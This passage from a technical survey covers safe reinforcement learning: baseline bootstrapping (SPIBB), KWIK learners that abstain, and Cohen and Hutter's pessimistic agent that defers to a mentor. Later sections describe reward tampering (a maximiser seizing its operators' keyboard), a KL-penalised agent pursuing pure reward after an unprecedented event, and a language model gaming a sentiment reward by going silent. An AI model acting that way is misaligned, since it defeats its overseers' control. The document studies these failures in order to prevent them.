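Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even finding the worst environment for one given policy is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm avoids this difficulty by assuming that the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. That is reasonable if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, because the records then contain plenty of examples of that action. But Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline sometimes takes every action, the assumption amounts to trusting the estimated model completely.

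### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues kept the idea of mixing policies state by state but gave up the search for an exact optimum. Their method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* or SPIBB, draws on earlier work on learners that "know what they know". It has five steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the records, and build a model of the environment from the observed frequencies and average rewards.
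2. Mark every pair that appears fewer than N times, where N is a threshold set by the user.
3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, calculate the value of each action in the model.
4. In each state, give every marked action the same probability as the baseline does. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

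Laroche and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the policy that performs best in the model among those that copy the baseline on the marked pairs. If every action in a state is marked, the agent follows the baseline there.

The table shows step 4 in a state with three actions and a threshold of 10.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
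| Times in the records | 100 | 3 | 60 |
| Estimated value | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Greedy probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SPIBB probability | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The greedy learner puts all its probability on action 2 because of three records. SPIBB leaves action 2 at 0.3 and puts the other 0.7 on action 3, the better of the two well-recorded actions.

Suppose the estimates for actions 1 and 3 are correct and the true value of action 2 is v. The baseline earns 0.9 + 0.3v on average and SPIBB earns 1.4 + 0.3v. The uncertain action contributes the same amount to both, so SPIBB is better by 0.5 whatever v is. The greedy learner earns v, so it does worse than the baseline if v is below about 1.29.

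Laroche and colleagues call this algorithm Π_b-SPIBB. They also propose a variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, which uses the baseline's probability for a marked action as an upper limit. The two agree in the example above, since action 2 looks best and each gives it as much probability as it can. If the estimate for action 2 is 0.5 instead of 5, Π_b-SPIBB still gives 0.3 to action 2 and 0.7 to action 3, while Π≤b-SPIBB always takes action 3.

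If the low estimate is right, the variant earns 2 and the original earns 1.55. But three records could easily be misleading. If action 2 is really worth 5, the baseline earns 2.4 and the variant does worse than the baseline. The variant therefore has no safety proof, although it did better than the original in most of the experiments by Laroche and colleagues.

A pessimistic learner can make the same mistake. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions from methods that restrict which policies the agent may choose. Pessimistic value iteration lowers values, and with a large enough penalty it too would abandon action 2. SPIBB restricts policies, so it takes the uncertain action with the same probability as the baseline does.

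### What the SPIBB guarantee promises

For Π_b-SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) ln( 2SA·2^S / δ ) ) − predicted improvement

V is an upper limit on the size of the return, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. The square root limits the model's error on any pair that passes the threshold. It grows with the number of states because the model has to estimate a probability for each possible next state. The last term is the model's predicted improvement over the baseline. If that is larger than the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. Raising N reduces the error term but marks more pairs, which leaves the agent less room to improve.

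The marked pairs add no separate error term because the proof treats each trusted action, together with the baseline behaviour that follows it until the next trusted choice, as one long action whose results appear in the data. This works only if the baseline collected the data. The counts in the table would therefore be suspicious, since a baseline that chose action 2 with probability 0.3 should have taken it about 49 times in 163 visits.

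In a task with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between −1 and 1, N must be about 100 million for each pair to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, without counting on any predicted improvement. In *More for Less* (2023), Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues reduced this to about 21 million by changing the proof but not the algorithm. They break each transition into a chain of two-way splits, where the next state is either the first on a list or a later one, then either the second or a later one, and so on. The required N then grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than in proportion to it. A sharper version of their bound still needs over 10 million records per pair, which they call infeasible. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce the requirement further by using known structure in the environment.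 For example, if the same slip probability applied in every state, records from one state would be informative about the others.

In practice, users choose N by trial and error. Laroche and colleagues mostly report results for thresholds between 5 and 20. With N = 10, the error term in the 100-state task is over 300, but no two policies there can differ by more than 2. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at the thresholds people use. The cancellation in the worked state is still a good reason to expect the method to be safer than a greedy learner, but only experiments can show how much safer.

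A held-out test can also give a usable guarantee. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the learned policy can abstain, and the baseline then decides. The algorithm tests the combined policy on data it has not used and adopts it only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement over the baseline is positive. This combines fallback in individual cases with the kind of final test that Thomas and colleagues proposed. For long tasks, a test based on importance sampling would still have the problem of extreme weights.

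### Soft limits and estimated baselines

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt: with N = 10, nine records count for nothing and ten earn full trust. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget ε for each state:

Σ e(s, a) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the actions, and e(s, a) is an error estimate that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of records n. The agent can therefore make larger changes to the probabilities of well-recorded actions than to those of rare ones. With e = 1/√n and a budget of 0.1, the agent in the worked state could move 0.44 of probability from action 1 to action 3, but only 0.15 from action 1 to action 2. The agent estimates that the smaller move is worth more, so it takes a limited risk on action 2 that the original SPIBB forbids. The original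 is the special case in which the error of a marked pair is infinite.

Nadjahi and colleagues' proof that their algorithms are safe assumes that uncertainty cannot grow too much from one step to the next, which Scholl and colleagues showed is false in general. If a state leads to n other states with equal probability, each of those gets about 1/n of the visits, so its error is about √n times as large as the first state's. This breaks the assumption whenever √n is greater than 1/γ, so at γ = 0.95 two successor states are enough. Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions be at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the recorded returns that followed each action. In their experiments, the bounds of the provably safe methods also needed huge amounts of data to be useful.

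Limiting how far the policy may move also supports guarantees for agents that keep learning as they act. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study agents that learn a world model, a simulator built from experience. They prove that performance improves steadily if each update stays within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy. The baseline here is the agent's own latest policy.

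All these methods need to know the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital cannot read off from its doctors. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from how often each action appears in each state. In the worked state, the estimate would be 0.61, 0.02 and 0.37. They proved that the guarantee survives with lower confidence, 1 − δ − 2δ′, and an extra margin of

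(2R / (1 − γ)) × √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2K )

where R is the largest possible reward, K is the number of recorded runs and δ′ is set by the user. With 25 states, 4 actions, δ′ = 0.05 and 10,000 runs, the extra margin is a quarter of the largest possible return.

### When the baseline is a poor guide

A policy guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline can still cause harm if the baseline does. If a hospital's protocol harms one patient in 50, a new policy that harms patients at the same rate can meet the guarantee. A policy that harms more patients could also meet it, if gains elsewhere kept its average return at least as high as the protocol's.

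In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) make this objection to SPIBB and add a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions before the agent optimises. The user labels some states as unsafe and others as targets. The algorithm uses the records to estimate a plausible range for each transition probability. For each action, it then calculates the chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in those ranges and the safest possible behaviour afterwards. SPIBB may use only actions whose chance meets a set threshold.

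The shield gives an absolute standard of safety, which SPIBB lacks, but it requires more knowledge, because somebody has to identify the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible. The threshold also does not account for risks the agent has already taken. With a threshold of 95%, an agent could take a 5% risk ten times in a row and have about a 40% chance of disaster overall. A shield can only remove actions, so it cannot supply a safe one in a state where every action falls below the threshold.

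SPIBB follows the baseline wherever records are scarce, so in unfamiliar states it is only as safe as the baseline. This is sensible if the baseline is an experienced doctor. But if the coffee robot's baseline is an older program that has also seen only clear worktops, its behaviour near a vase is just as untested. SPIBB copies that behaviour, so it does no worse than the baseline in that state, but it still breaks the vase if the baseline does. If vases began to appear only after the records ended, the guarantee no longer holds, as with the theorems on pessimism. The problem is even clearer when the baseline is estimated, since the method of Simão and colleagues gives every action equal probability in a state that never appears in the data.

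## Theorems on learners that can say "I don't know"

Pessimistic methods and baseline methods give the agent an action in every state, even where the records contain nothing useful. Other research lets a learner decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a strict version of this idea, known as KWIK.

A KWIK learner has to predict the values of an unknown function. It knows a class H of candidate functions, and the true function is one of them. Each round goes as follows:

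1. The environment picks an input, which may be the most awkward one available.
2. The learner either predicts the function's value or answers "I don't know".
3. If the learner predicts, it must be within ε of the truth. One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner answers "I don't know", it observes the true value, possibly with noise. Otherwise it observes nothing.

The probability of failure must be at most δ. A learner could meet this requirement by never predicting, so the definition also sets a limit, B, on how many times it may answer "I don't know", however long the run lasts. Li and colleagues want B to grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

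The KWIK definition does not restrict where the inputs come from, so a KWIK guarantee still holds if the inputs shift, provided the function being learned stays the same. This matters for an agent because its predictions affect its actions and therefore its later inputs.

### Ruling out candidates

The simplest general KWIK method, the *enumeration algorithm*, works for any finite class without noise. The learner keeps a list of the candidates that fit everything it has observed. If they all agree about an input, it gives their answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", observes the correct answer and removes the candidates that were wrong.

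Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. Suppose it has three regulars, Ana, Ben and Cleo. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. That gives six candidates, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker. In truth, Ana starts the fights and Cleo prevents them.

- Ana and Ben come in. The two candidates with Cleo as peacemaker predict a fight and the other four predict none. The learner answers "I don't know", sees a fight and crosses out the four.
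- Ana and Cleo come in. Both remaining candidates predict no fight, so the learner does too, although it does not yet know who the instigator is.
- Ana comes in alone. The two candidates disagree, so the learner answers "I don't know" again. It sees a fight, which leaves only the true candidate.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one candidate, so the learner gives that answer at most |H| − 1 times, or five times here. With 20 regulars there are 380 candidates, so the limit is 379. A learner that memorised the outcome for each possible group might say "I don't know" over a million times.

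### The price of never being wrong

The enumeration bound is small only if the class is small. Suppose the environment chooses a secret string of n bits, and in each round it shows the learner a string and asks whether it is the secret. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" every time until it is wrong, and after that one mistake it knows the secret.

A KWIK learner cannot take that risk, because any string it has not seen before might be the secret. In the worst case it answers "I don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times (1,048,575 times for 20 bits). *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for complete certainty "excessively strong" for this reason.

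The best KWIK bound for a problem can be larger than the best mistake bound, but never smaller. If a KWIK algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most B times, replacing each of those outputs with a guess gives an ordinary predictor that makes at most B mistakes.

### Coins and linear functions

With noisy observations, a KWIK learner predicts an average or a probability instead of the next outcome. For a biased coin, it has to state the probability of heads to within ε. It can answer "I don't know" until it has seen

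ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

tosses, and then report the proportion of heads. This is Hoeffding's inequality solved for the number of observations. At 95% confidence, the learner needs 185 tosses for an accuracy of 0.1 and about 18,400 for an accuracy of 0.01. It still cannot predict the next toss, but it no longer has to answer "I don't know". The framework therefore counts only epistemic uncertainty as ignorance.

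Li and colleagues also consider linear functions, in which the answer is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. Without noise, the learner needs to admit ignorance at most d times, because every later input is a combination of inputs it has already asked about. With noise, they report a bound of order d³/ε⁴ for accuracy ε, ignoring logarithms. For ten features and an accuracy of 0.1, the bounds are 10 admissions without noise and around 10 million with it, before constants.

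### Why a KWIK explorer is optimistic

Li and colleagues designed the framework for exploration. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses among three routes to the same place. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. On its first trip, the agent takes the middle route, which costs 13. A learner that fits weights to this experience might settle on 1, 1 and 1, which match every cost seen so far and predict 14 for the top route. The agent would then take the middle route forever, although the top route actually costs 12.

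A KWIK learner detects that the costs it has observed are not enough to work out the cost of one kind of road on the top route. The agent provisionally sets that cost to zero, tries the top route and finds that it has the lowest cost.

The same approach works in an MDP. The agent runs a separate coin learner for each combination of state, action and next state. With S states and A actions, the total number of admissions is at most of order

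(S²A / ε²) × ln(SA/δ)

The R-max algorithm, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, treats a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it often enough, and plans as though every unknown pair led to the highest possible reward. If the plan stays among known pairs, it is close to the best possible because the model is accurate there. If the plan leads to an unknown pair, the agent collects data, which can happen only a limited number of times. R-max therefore follows a poor policy on only a polynomial number of steps.

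R-max and SPIBB both sort state-action pairs by how often they appear, but SPIBB cautiously copies the baseline on the rare pairs, while R-max does the opposite and seeks them out. In Heaven or Hell, R-max would immediately try one of the two actions. The efficiency guarantee permits this because it measures the agent's performance only from its current state.

A learner can admit ignorance without being optimistic. A designer could give unknown state-action pairs the lowest possible value, but the agent would then avoid them and might never get the observations that the KWIK bound relies on. In the KWIK framework, the learner gets the true answer just by admitting ignorance, whereas a robot has to try the action or ask someone to find out.

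Abernethy, Amin and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning*, make the cost of trying explicit. They study bandits with very many situations and actions, such as choosing an advert for each visitor to a website. Their agent uses a KWIK learner's predictions to search for the best action. If the learner answers "I don't know" about an action, the agent takes that action to find out. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, its average regret over T rounds is at most

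B/T + ε + δ

The first term adds at most 1 for each unknown action the agent tries. That is reasonable when the error is a badly chosen advert, but not when it is irreparable.

Abernethy and colleagues also proved that ordinary accurate prediction cannot always replace KWIK learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are problems where an efficient learner can predict rewards with sublinear regret, but no efficient agent can choose actions with sublinear regret. A predictor that is usually right may still be wrong about the actions the agent most needs to compare, and its average accuracy does not show which actions those are.

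### Trading a few mistakes for fewer admissions

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) asked how much a learner gains if it is allowed to make k mistakes. Their learner sees the true answer in every round, even when it predicts, so it finds out when it is wrong.

Suppose the learner starts with a set H of candidates, each question has two possible answers, and one mistake is allowed. For each question, the learner counts how many remaining candidates support each answer. If fewer than √|H| support the minority answer, it gives the majority answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", which removes at least √|H| candidates whichever answer is right, so this can happen at most √|H| times. If the learner makes its one mistake, fewer than √|H| candidates remain. From then on it says "I don't know" whenever they disagree, which removes at least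 one candidate each time. In total, it says "I don't know" at most 2√|H| times.

With k mistakes, the bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million candidates it gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

The last row comes from always following the majority of the candidates, since each mistake then removes at least half of them. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. A person with one egg has to test the floors one by one, but a person with two eggs needs only about 14 drops for a 100-floor building.

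If a mistake is as bad as 1,000 admissions, allowing two mistakes gives the lowest total under these bounds, equivalent to 2,300 admissions. If a mistake is irreparable, only the first row is acceptable.

Keeping a list of a million candidates is slow, so Sayedi and colleagues designed faster algorithms for particular classes. One of them suits problems like finding out which of 20 ingredients a person is allergic to. The learner predicts a reaction if a meal contains a known culprit, and no reaction if every ingredient has been cleared. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know" when exactly one ingredient is undecided and predicts a reaction when two or more are. Each "I don't know" settles one ingredient and each mistake clears at least two, so a learner that makes M mistakes says "I don't know" at most 20 − 2M times. The kind of mistake also matters, and here every mistake is a false alarm,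 so the learner never predicts that a dangerous meal is safe. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2014) later gave efficient algorithms for this class with a near-optimal trade-off between mistakes and "I don't know" answers.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

A KWIK learner's confidence depends on the assumption that H contains the true function. Suppose both Ana and Ben start fights in the bar, and Cleo still prevents them. The learner would see the same evenings as before and conclude that Ana is the only instigator. When Ben came in alone, it would predict no fight and be wrong. Because it had made a prediction, it would not observe the outcome, so it could keep making the same mistake.

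Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the definition to allow some unavoidable error in the candidates. They proved that an efficient learner under this definition still gives an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but that learning can be substantially slower even in simple problems. The approach also requires knowing roughly how wrong the best candidate could be.

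Noise also slows learning when the truth is in the class, because a single observation can no longer rule out a candidate. Li and colleagues therefore add up each candidate's squared errors over the rounds in which the candidates clearly disagree. To choose between two candidate probabilities with an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their method may need about 3,300 such rounds, compared with one if there were no noise.

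### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

In later work on prediction, to *abstain* usually means to give no answer. Much of this work concerns *selective classification*, in which a learner trains on a fixed sample and then rejects some new cases. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) gave a method for noisy data that, with high probability, matches the best predictor in the class on every case it does not reject. This guarantee is weaker than correctness, but a learner can achieve it when the labels are noisy.

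Learning is harder when an adversary chooses the inputs in sequence. Suppose a learner has to decide whether each proposed dose of a drug is below an unknown safe limit, which could be any number between 0 and 1. The adversary can forever propose doses inside the range that is still undecided, so each time the learner has to abstain or risk a mistake.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a less hostile setting. Ordinary inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others, and the learner is never told which are which. The learner is penalized for mistakes on any input, but for abstaining only on ordinary ones. If it knows the distribution, it can measure how many ordinary inputs each possible label would leave undecided. It abstains if both labels would leave many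 undecided, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues improved this rule in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026). For the drug problem with a million inputs, their version makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two ordinary inputs.

The guarantee is much weaker if the learner does not know the distribution. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved that for any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force either about T^α mistakes or about T^(1−α) wrong abstentions over T inputs. Blanchard and colleagues then found algorithms that match this trade-off against an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance. Ignoring constants, a learner for the drug problem with a million inputs could make about 1,000 mistakes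 and 1,000 wrong abstentions, or about 100 mistakes and 10,000 wrong abstentions. These rates hold even if the learner sees the true label only when it predicts. This is the reverse of the KWIK rule and is closer to the situation of an agent that uses a fallback policy.

All these results assume that some function in the class gives every label correctly. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) removes that assumption for several classes, including linear classifiers and some neural networks. The method uses pairs of functions that enclose a candidate from above and below, predicting where the two agree and abstaining where they differ. Over T rounds, ignoring factors that depend on the class, it makes at most about T^(2/3) wrong abstentions and T^(2/3) more mistakes than the best function, or 10,000 of each in a million rounds.

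The theorems don't penalize abstentions on inserted inputs, which is a weakness when the learner is an agent that acts. If the agent's own actions take it into unfamiliar states, the theorems set no limit on how often it abstains there. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next and starts on it early. If the processor abstains, it waits for the answer and loses a little time. Waiting can be dangerous for other agents, such as a car on a level crossing when a train is coming.

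## A theoretical agent that assumes the worst and defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that judges every plan by its worst plausible outcome and can hand any decision to a trusted mentor, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

The agent's environment need not be an MDP. What happens next can depend on the entire history, and nothing ever resets. The agent works with a list of *world-models*. Each one gives the probability of every possible observation and reward, given the history so far and the next action. The list may be infinite and could include every environment that a computer can simulate. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is on it. At each step, the agent does the following:

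1. Update the weight of each world-model by Bayes' rule, so that models that predicted the latest observation well gain weight. The weights always sum to 1.
2. Take models from the top of the ranking until their weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
3. Find each policy's lowest value among those models, and select the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Call that value Y.
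4. Draw one world-model at random according to the weights, and in the same way draw one model of how the mentor behaves. Calculate the value X that the mentor would earn if both were correct.
5. Defer to the mentor if X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y = 0. Otherwise follow the selected policy.

In symbols, the policy in step 3 maximises

min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν)

where M_β is the set of models from step 2 and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The designers keep all real rewards above zero, so Y = 0 means that every policy has a worst case unlike anything the agent has experienced.

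### A toy case with four models

Suppose the coffee robot meets its first vase and can only sweep it aside or reach around it. The robot has four world-models.

| World-model | Weight | Value of sweeping | Value of reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the vase is worthless | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B: the owner quite likes the vase | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C: the owner treasures the vase | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
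| D: any movement near the vase ends all reward | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Raising β brings more of these models into the worst case:

| β | Models considered | Worst case, sweeping | Worst case, reaching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.9 | 0.7 | Sweep |
| 0.8 | A, B | 0.8 | 0.7 | Sweep |
| 0.9 | A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.6 | Reach |
| 0.99 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | Defer |

The robot may also defer at lower values of β. At β = 0.9, Y is 0.6. If the robot draws model A and a mentor-model that sweeps, X is 0.9, which is 0.3 more than Y. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, the robot then defers with probability 0.3/2, or 15%.

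In the last row, all the actions tie at the lowest possible value. Plain pessimism failed in this case, but here the robot defers to the mentor. If the mentor reaches around the vase and the reward stays positive, the robot drops model D. Provided the other models predicted that reward equally well, the robot will reach around the next vase without help, even at β = 0.99.

### What Cohen and Hutter proved

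The performance theorem compares the agent's policy with the mentor's policy in the true environment μ. With probability 1,

lim inf [ V(agent, μ) − V(mentor, μ) ] ≥ 0

as time goes on, so in the limit the agent does at least as well as the mentor. The probability of deferring also tends to 0. Neither result comes with a deadline. The comparison also starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so an early disaster would not violate it.

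A separate theorem deals with disasters. An event E is any condition that a program can check from the history and the latest action, within limits on time and memory that depend on the agent's list of models. For every such event,

P( the agent never causes E for the first time ) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w_E

The mentor may still cause E, after which the theorem no longer applies to E. The quantity w_E is the starting weight of the world-model μ_E, which matches the true environment exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

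The proof relies on μ_E and the true model assigning the same probabilities to all observations before E, which keeps their weights in the same ratio until then. The chance that the true model's weight ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. So if β is close enough to 1, μ_E probably stays in the set of models that the agent considers. Any policy that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another policy or defers to the mentor.

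The designers therefore don't have to define "bad". They need only an upper limit on how hard the bad event is to compute, because the list contains a μ_E for every event simple enough to check, including events they never imagined. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event.

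However, the required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, β must be at least 0.99999999. More complicated events have smaller weights, so they require an even higher β.

### Why the agent aims only to match its mentor

An agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated, as the opening section described. Matching a mentor is therefore a less modest goal than it may look, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved the result with a mirror image of μ_E, an environment that matches the true one until the agent has tried some course of action a certain number of times, and then gives the maximum reward forever.

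The agent can never rule this environment out without another try, so it never stops trying. If each dangerous attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The same paper introduced an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor or any of three agents with the stronger guarantee. When Mentee acts on its own, it maximises average reward, so a wrong generalisation could still lead it into disaster. The pessimistic agent adds a safeguard for those steps.

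### Beneficial firsts and harmful precedents

The safety theorem applies equally to good and bad events. Suppose the coffee robot sees smoke, and nobody has ever pressed the fire alarm in its presence. A world-model in which pressing the alarm ends all reward fits the evidence as well as the true model does, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot will not press it. A reader commenting on a copy of Cohen's post described an agent that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance".

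The mentor could press the alarm instead, but the robot is certain to defer only when Y = 0. If standing still has even a small positive worst-case value, whether the robot defers depends on the random draw. Once the mentor has pressed the alarm and the reward has continued, the robot can drop the world-model that kept it from pressing the alarm itself.

The theorem also gives no protection against kinds of harm that the mentor has already caused. If the mentor once knocked a vase off the worktop and the reward continued, the robot may do it too, perhaps more often than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. That is an improvement here, but the same process could turn a mentor's rare lapse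 into a habit if the lapse happened to bring a high reward. Breaking a hundred vases in a day would still be unprecedented, but it is a more complicated event than breaking one, so preventing it may take a higher β.

### How much pessimism the agent can afford

Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when its list of models is very simple. In the forum post, Cohen adds that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human, and that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantee. Rohin Shah comments on the post that such an agent might always defer to its mentor and so be useless.

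Literally permanent deferral would contradict the theorem that the probability of deferring tends to 0. But the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and there is reason to expect it to take a long time. Almost any action is the first of its kind under some description, such as the first action after step one million. With a higher β, the agent considers more world-models in which one of these firsts ends all reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that if the list covers every computable environment, confidence that rewards will never collapse can grow more slowly than any computable function.

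Cohen and Hutter reply informally that a moderately pessimistic agent could still outperform a human mentor. An agent with β = 0.99 should act on patterns that are more than 99% likely to be real given its evidence, and people often miss such patterns.

Moderate pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. In Cohen's example, a program considers it possible that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward maximiser might seize the keyboard. A pessimist that takes both hypotheses seriously gives this plan a low value, because seizing the keyboard would not satisfy the operators. Cohen expects this to work with a much lower β than the theorem requires, though Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter.

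### Imitating the mentor cautiously

A designer who does not trust the reward can have the agent imitate the mentor instead. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies pessimism to models of the mentor's behaviour. The agent keeps the most probable of these models and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the mentor for help.

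Suppose one model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The agent goes left with probability 0.4, right with probability 0.3, and asks the mentor with probability 0.3. If the models agreed, it would not ask. As long as the true model of the mentor stays in the set, the agent never takes an action by itself that the mentor would never take.

A parameter α determines how much weight a model needs to stay in the set, and w is the starting weight of the true model. The true model stays in the set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If A is the number of actions and θ is the probability of asking at each step, then

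E[ sum of θ³ over all steps ] ≤ (A / α³) × (24/w + 12)

The agent can ask the mentor for help infinitely many times, but it asks less and less often. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the limit is about 5 trillion.

In a toy simulation of a travel agency, the agent did far better than this kind of bound might suggest. It had about half a million possible models of an employee who chose restaurants for fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

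Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the chance of any event that would be unlikely if the mentor made every decision. With the numbers above, this bound guarantees nothing unless the event's probability under the mentor begins with thousands of zeros after the decimal point. The guarantee is much more useful for things the mentor would never do. The bound also requires the true model to be on the list, which they concede is often unrealistic for a human mentor.

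### Staying close to a policy people trust

Developers of language models often combine reward with imitation. They train a *base policy* to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that earns more reward, with a penalty for departing from the base policy. They usually measure this departure by the *KL divergence*, in units called nats. If the new policy always gives an answer that the base policy would give once in 22,000 tries, the divergence is about 10 nats.

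Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that this penalty can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator. For each model of the human demonstrator, the imitator also considers a second model that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues only reward. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second model has about a millionth of the first one's weight. Data from before the event doesn't change that ratio. After the event, the agent can follow the second model for the rest of its life and incur a total penalty of at most about 14 nats, even if no human would act that way.

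Cohen, Bengio and colleagues produced a mild version of this failure in an experiment. They trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, after which the student's replies were mostly empty too. Another language model judged the untrained teacher better in 89% of comparisons. The experiment supports only part of the theory, since it did not test whether high-reward policies tend to be simple in general.

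The proposed remedy uses the cautious imitator of 2021 as the base policy. As long as the imitator's set of models includes the true model of the demonstrator, it never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If no acceptable action remains within the limit, the agent asks for help. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible.

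*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to checking another agent's actions. The checker calculates the probability of harm under each theory that still has enough weight and uses the highest one. The true theory is among them with high probability, and when it is, the checker's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. Unlike the pessimistic agent, the checker needs someone to specify what counts as harm.

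### A simpler pessimist

Ebtekar and Cohen replaced the search for the worst world-model with a change to the range of rewards. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. It then maximises average reward in the ordinary way. For example, if L is 1,000 and the agent thinks a new plan has a 0.5% chance of yielding −1,000 forever and will otherwise yield the maximum reward, the plan is worth about −4. The agent would much rather follow a familiar routine worth 0.8. If even the best policy is worth −1 or less, the agent lets a mentor act.

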